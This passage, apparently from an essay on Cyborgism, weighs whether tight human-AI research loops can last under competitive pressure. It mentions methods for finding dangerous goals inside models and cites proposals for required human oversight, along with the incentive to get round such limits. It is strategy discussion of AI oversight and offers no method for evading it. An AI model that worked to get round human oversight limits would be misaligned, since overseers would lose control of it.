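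This matters for *Cyborgism* because its safety case concerns the future of AI as a whole. But tight loops would serve its purpose if they lasted long enough, in the fields that matter, to produce results that faster teams also use. A method for finding dangerous goals inside a model would be valuable even if the people who discovered it later became too slow to compete.

Tight loops will last longer where a person's judgement improves the result enough to justify the wait, as Anthropic reports for the choice of research problems. That advantage could shrink if developers train models on people's choices, as Kees and janus foresaw they would be tempted to do. Where the advantage disappears, people would have to keep the slower method deliberately, through law, professional rules or agreements between competitors. Kulveit and colleagues include required human oversight among their proposals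 but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries that adopt such limits could fall behind those that don't.
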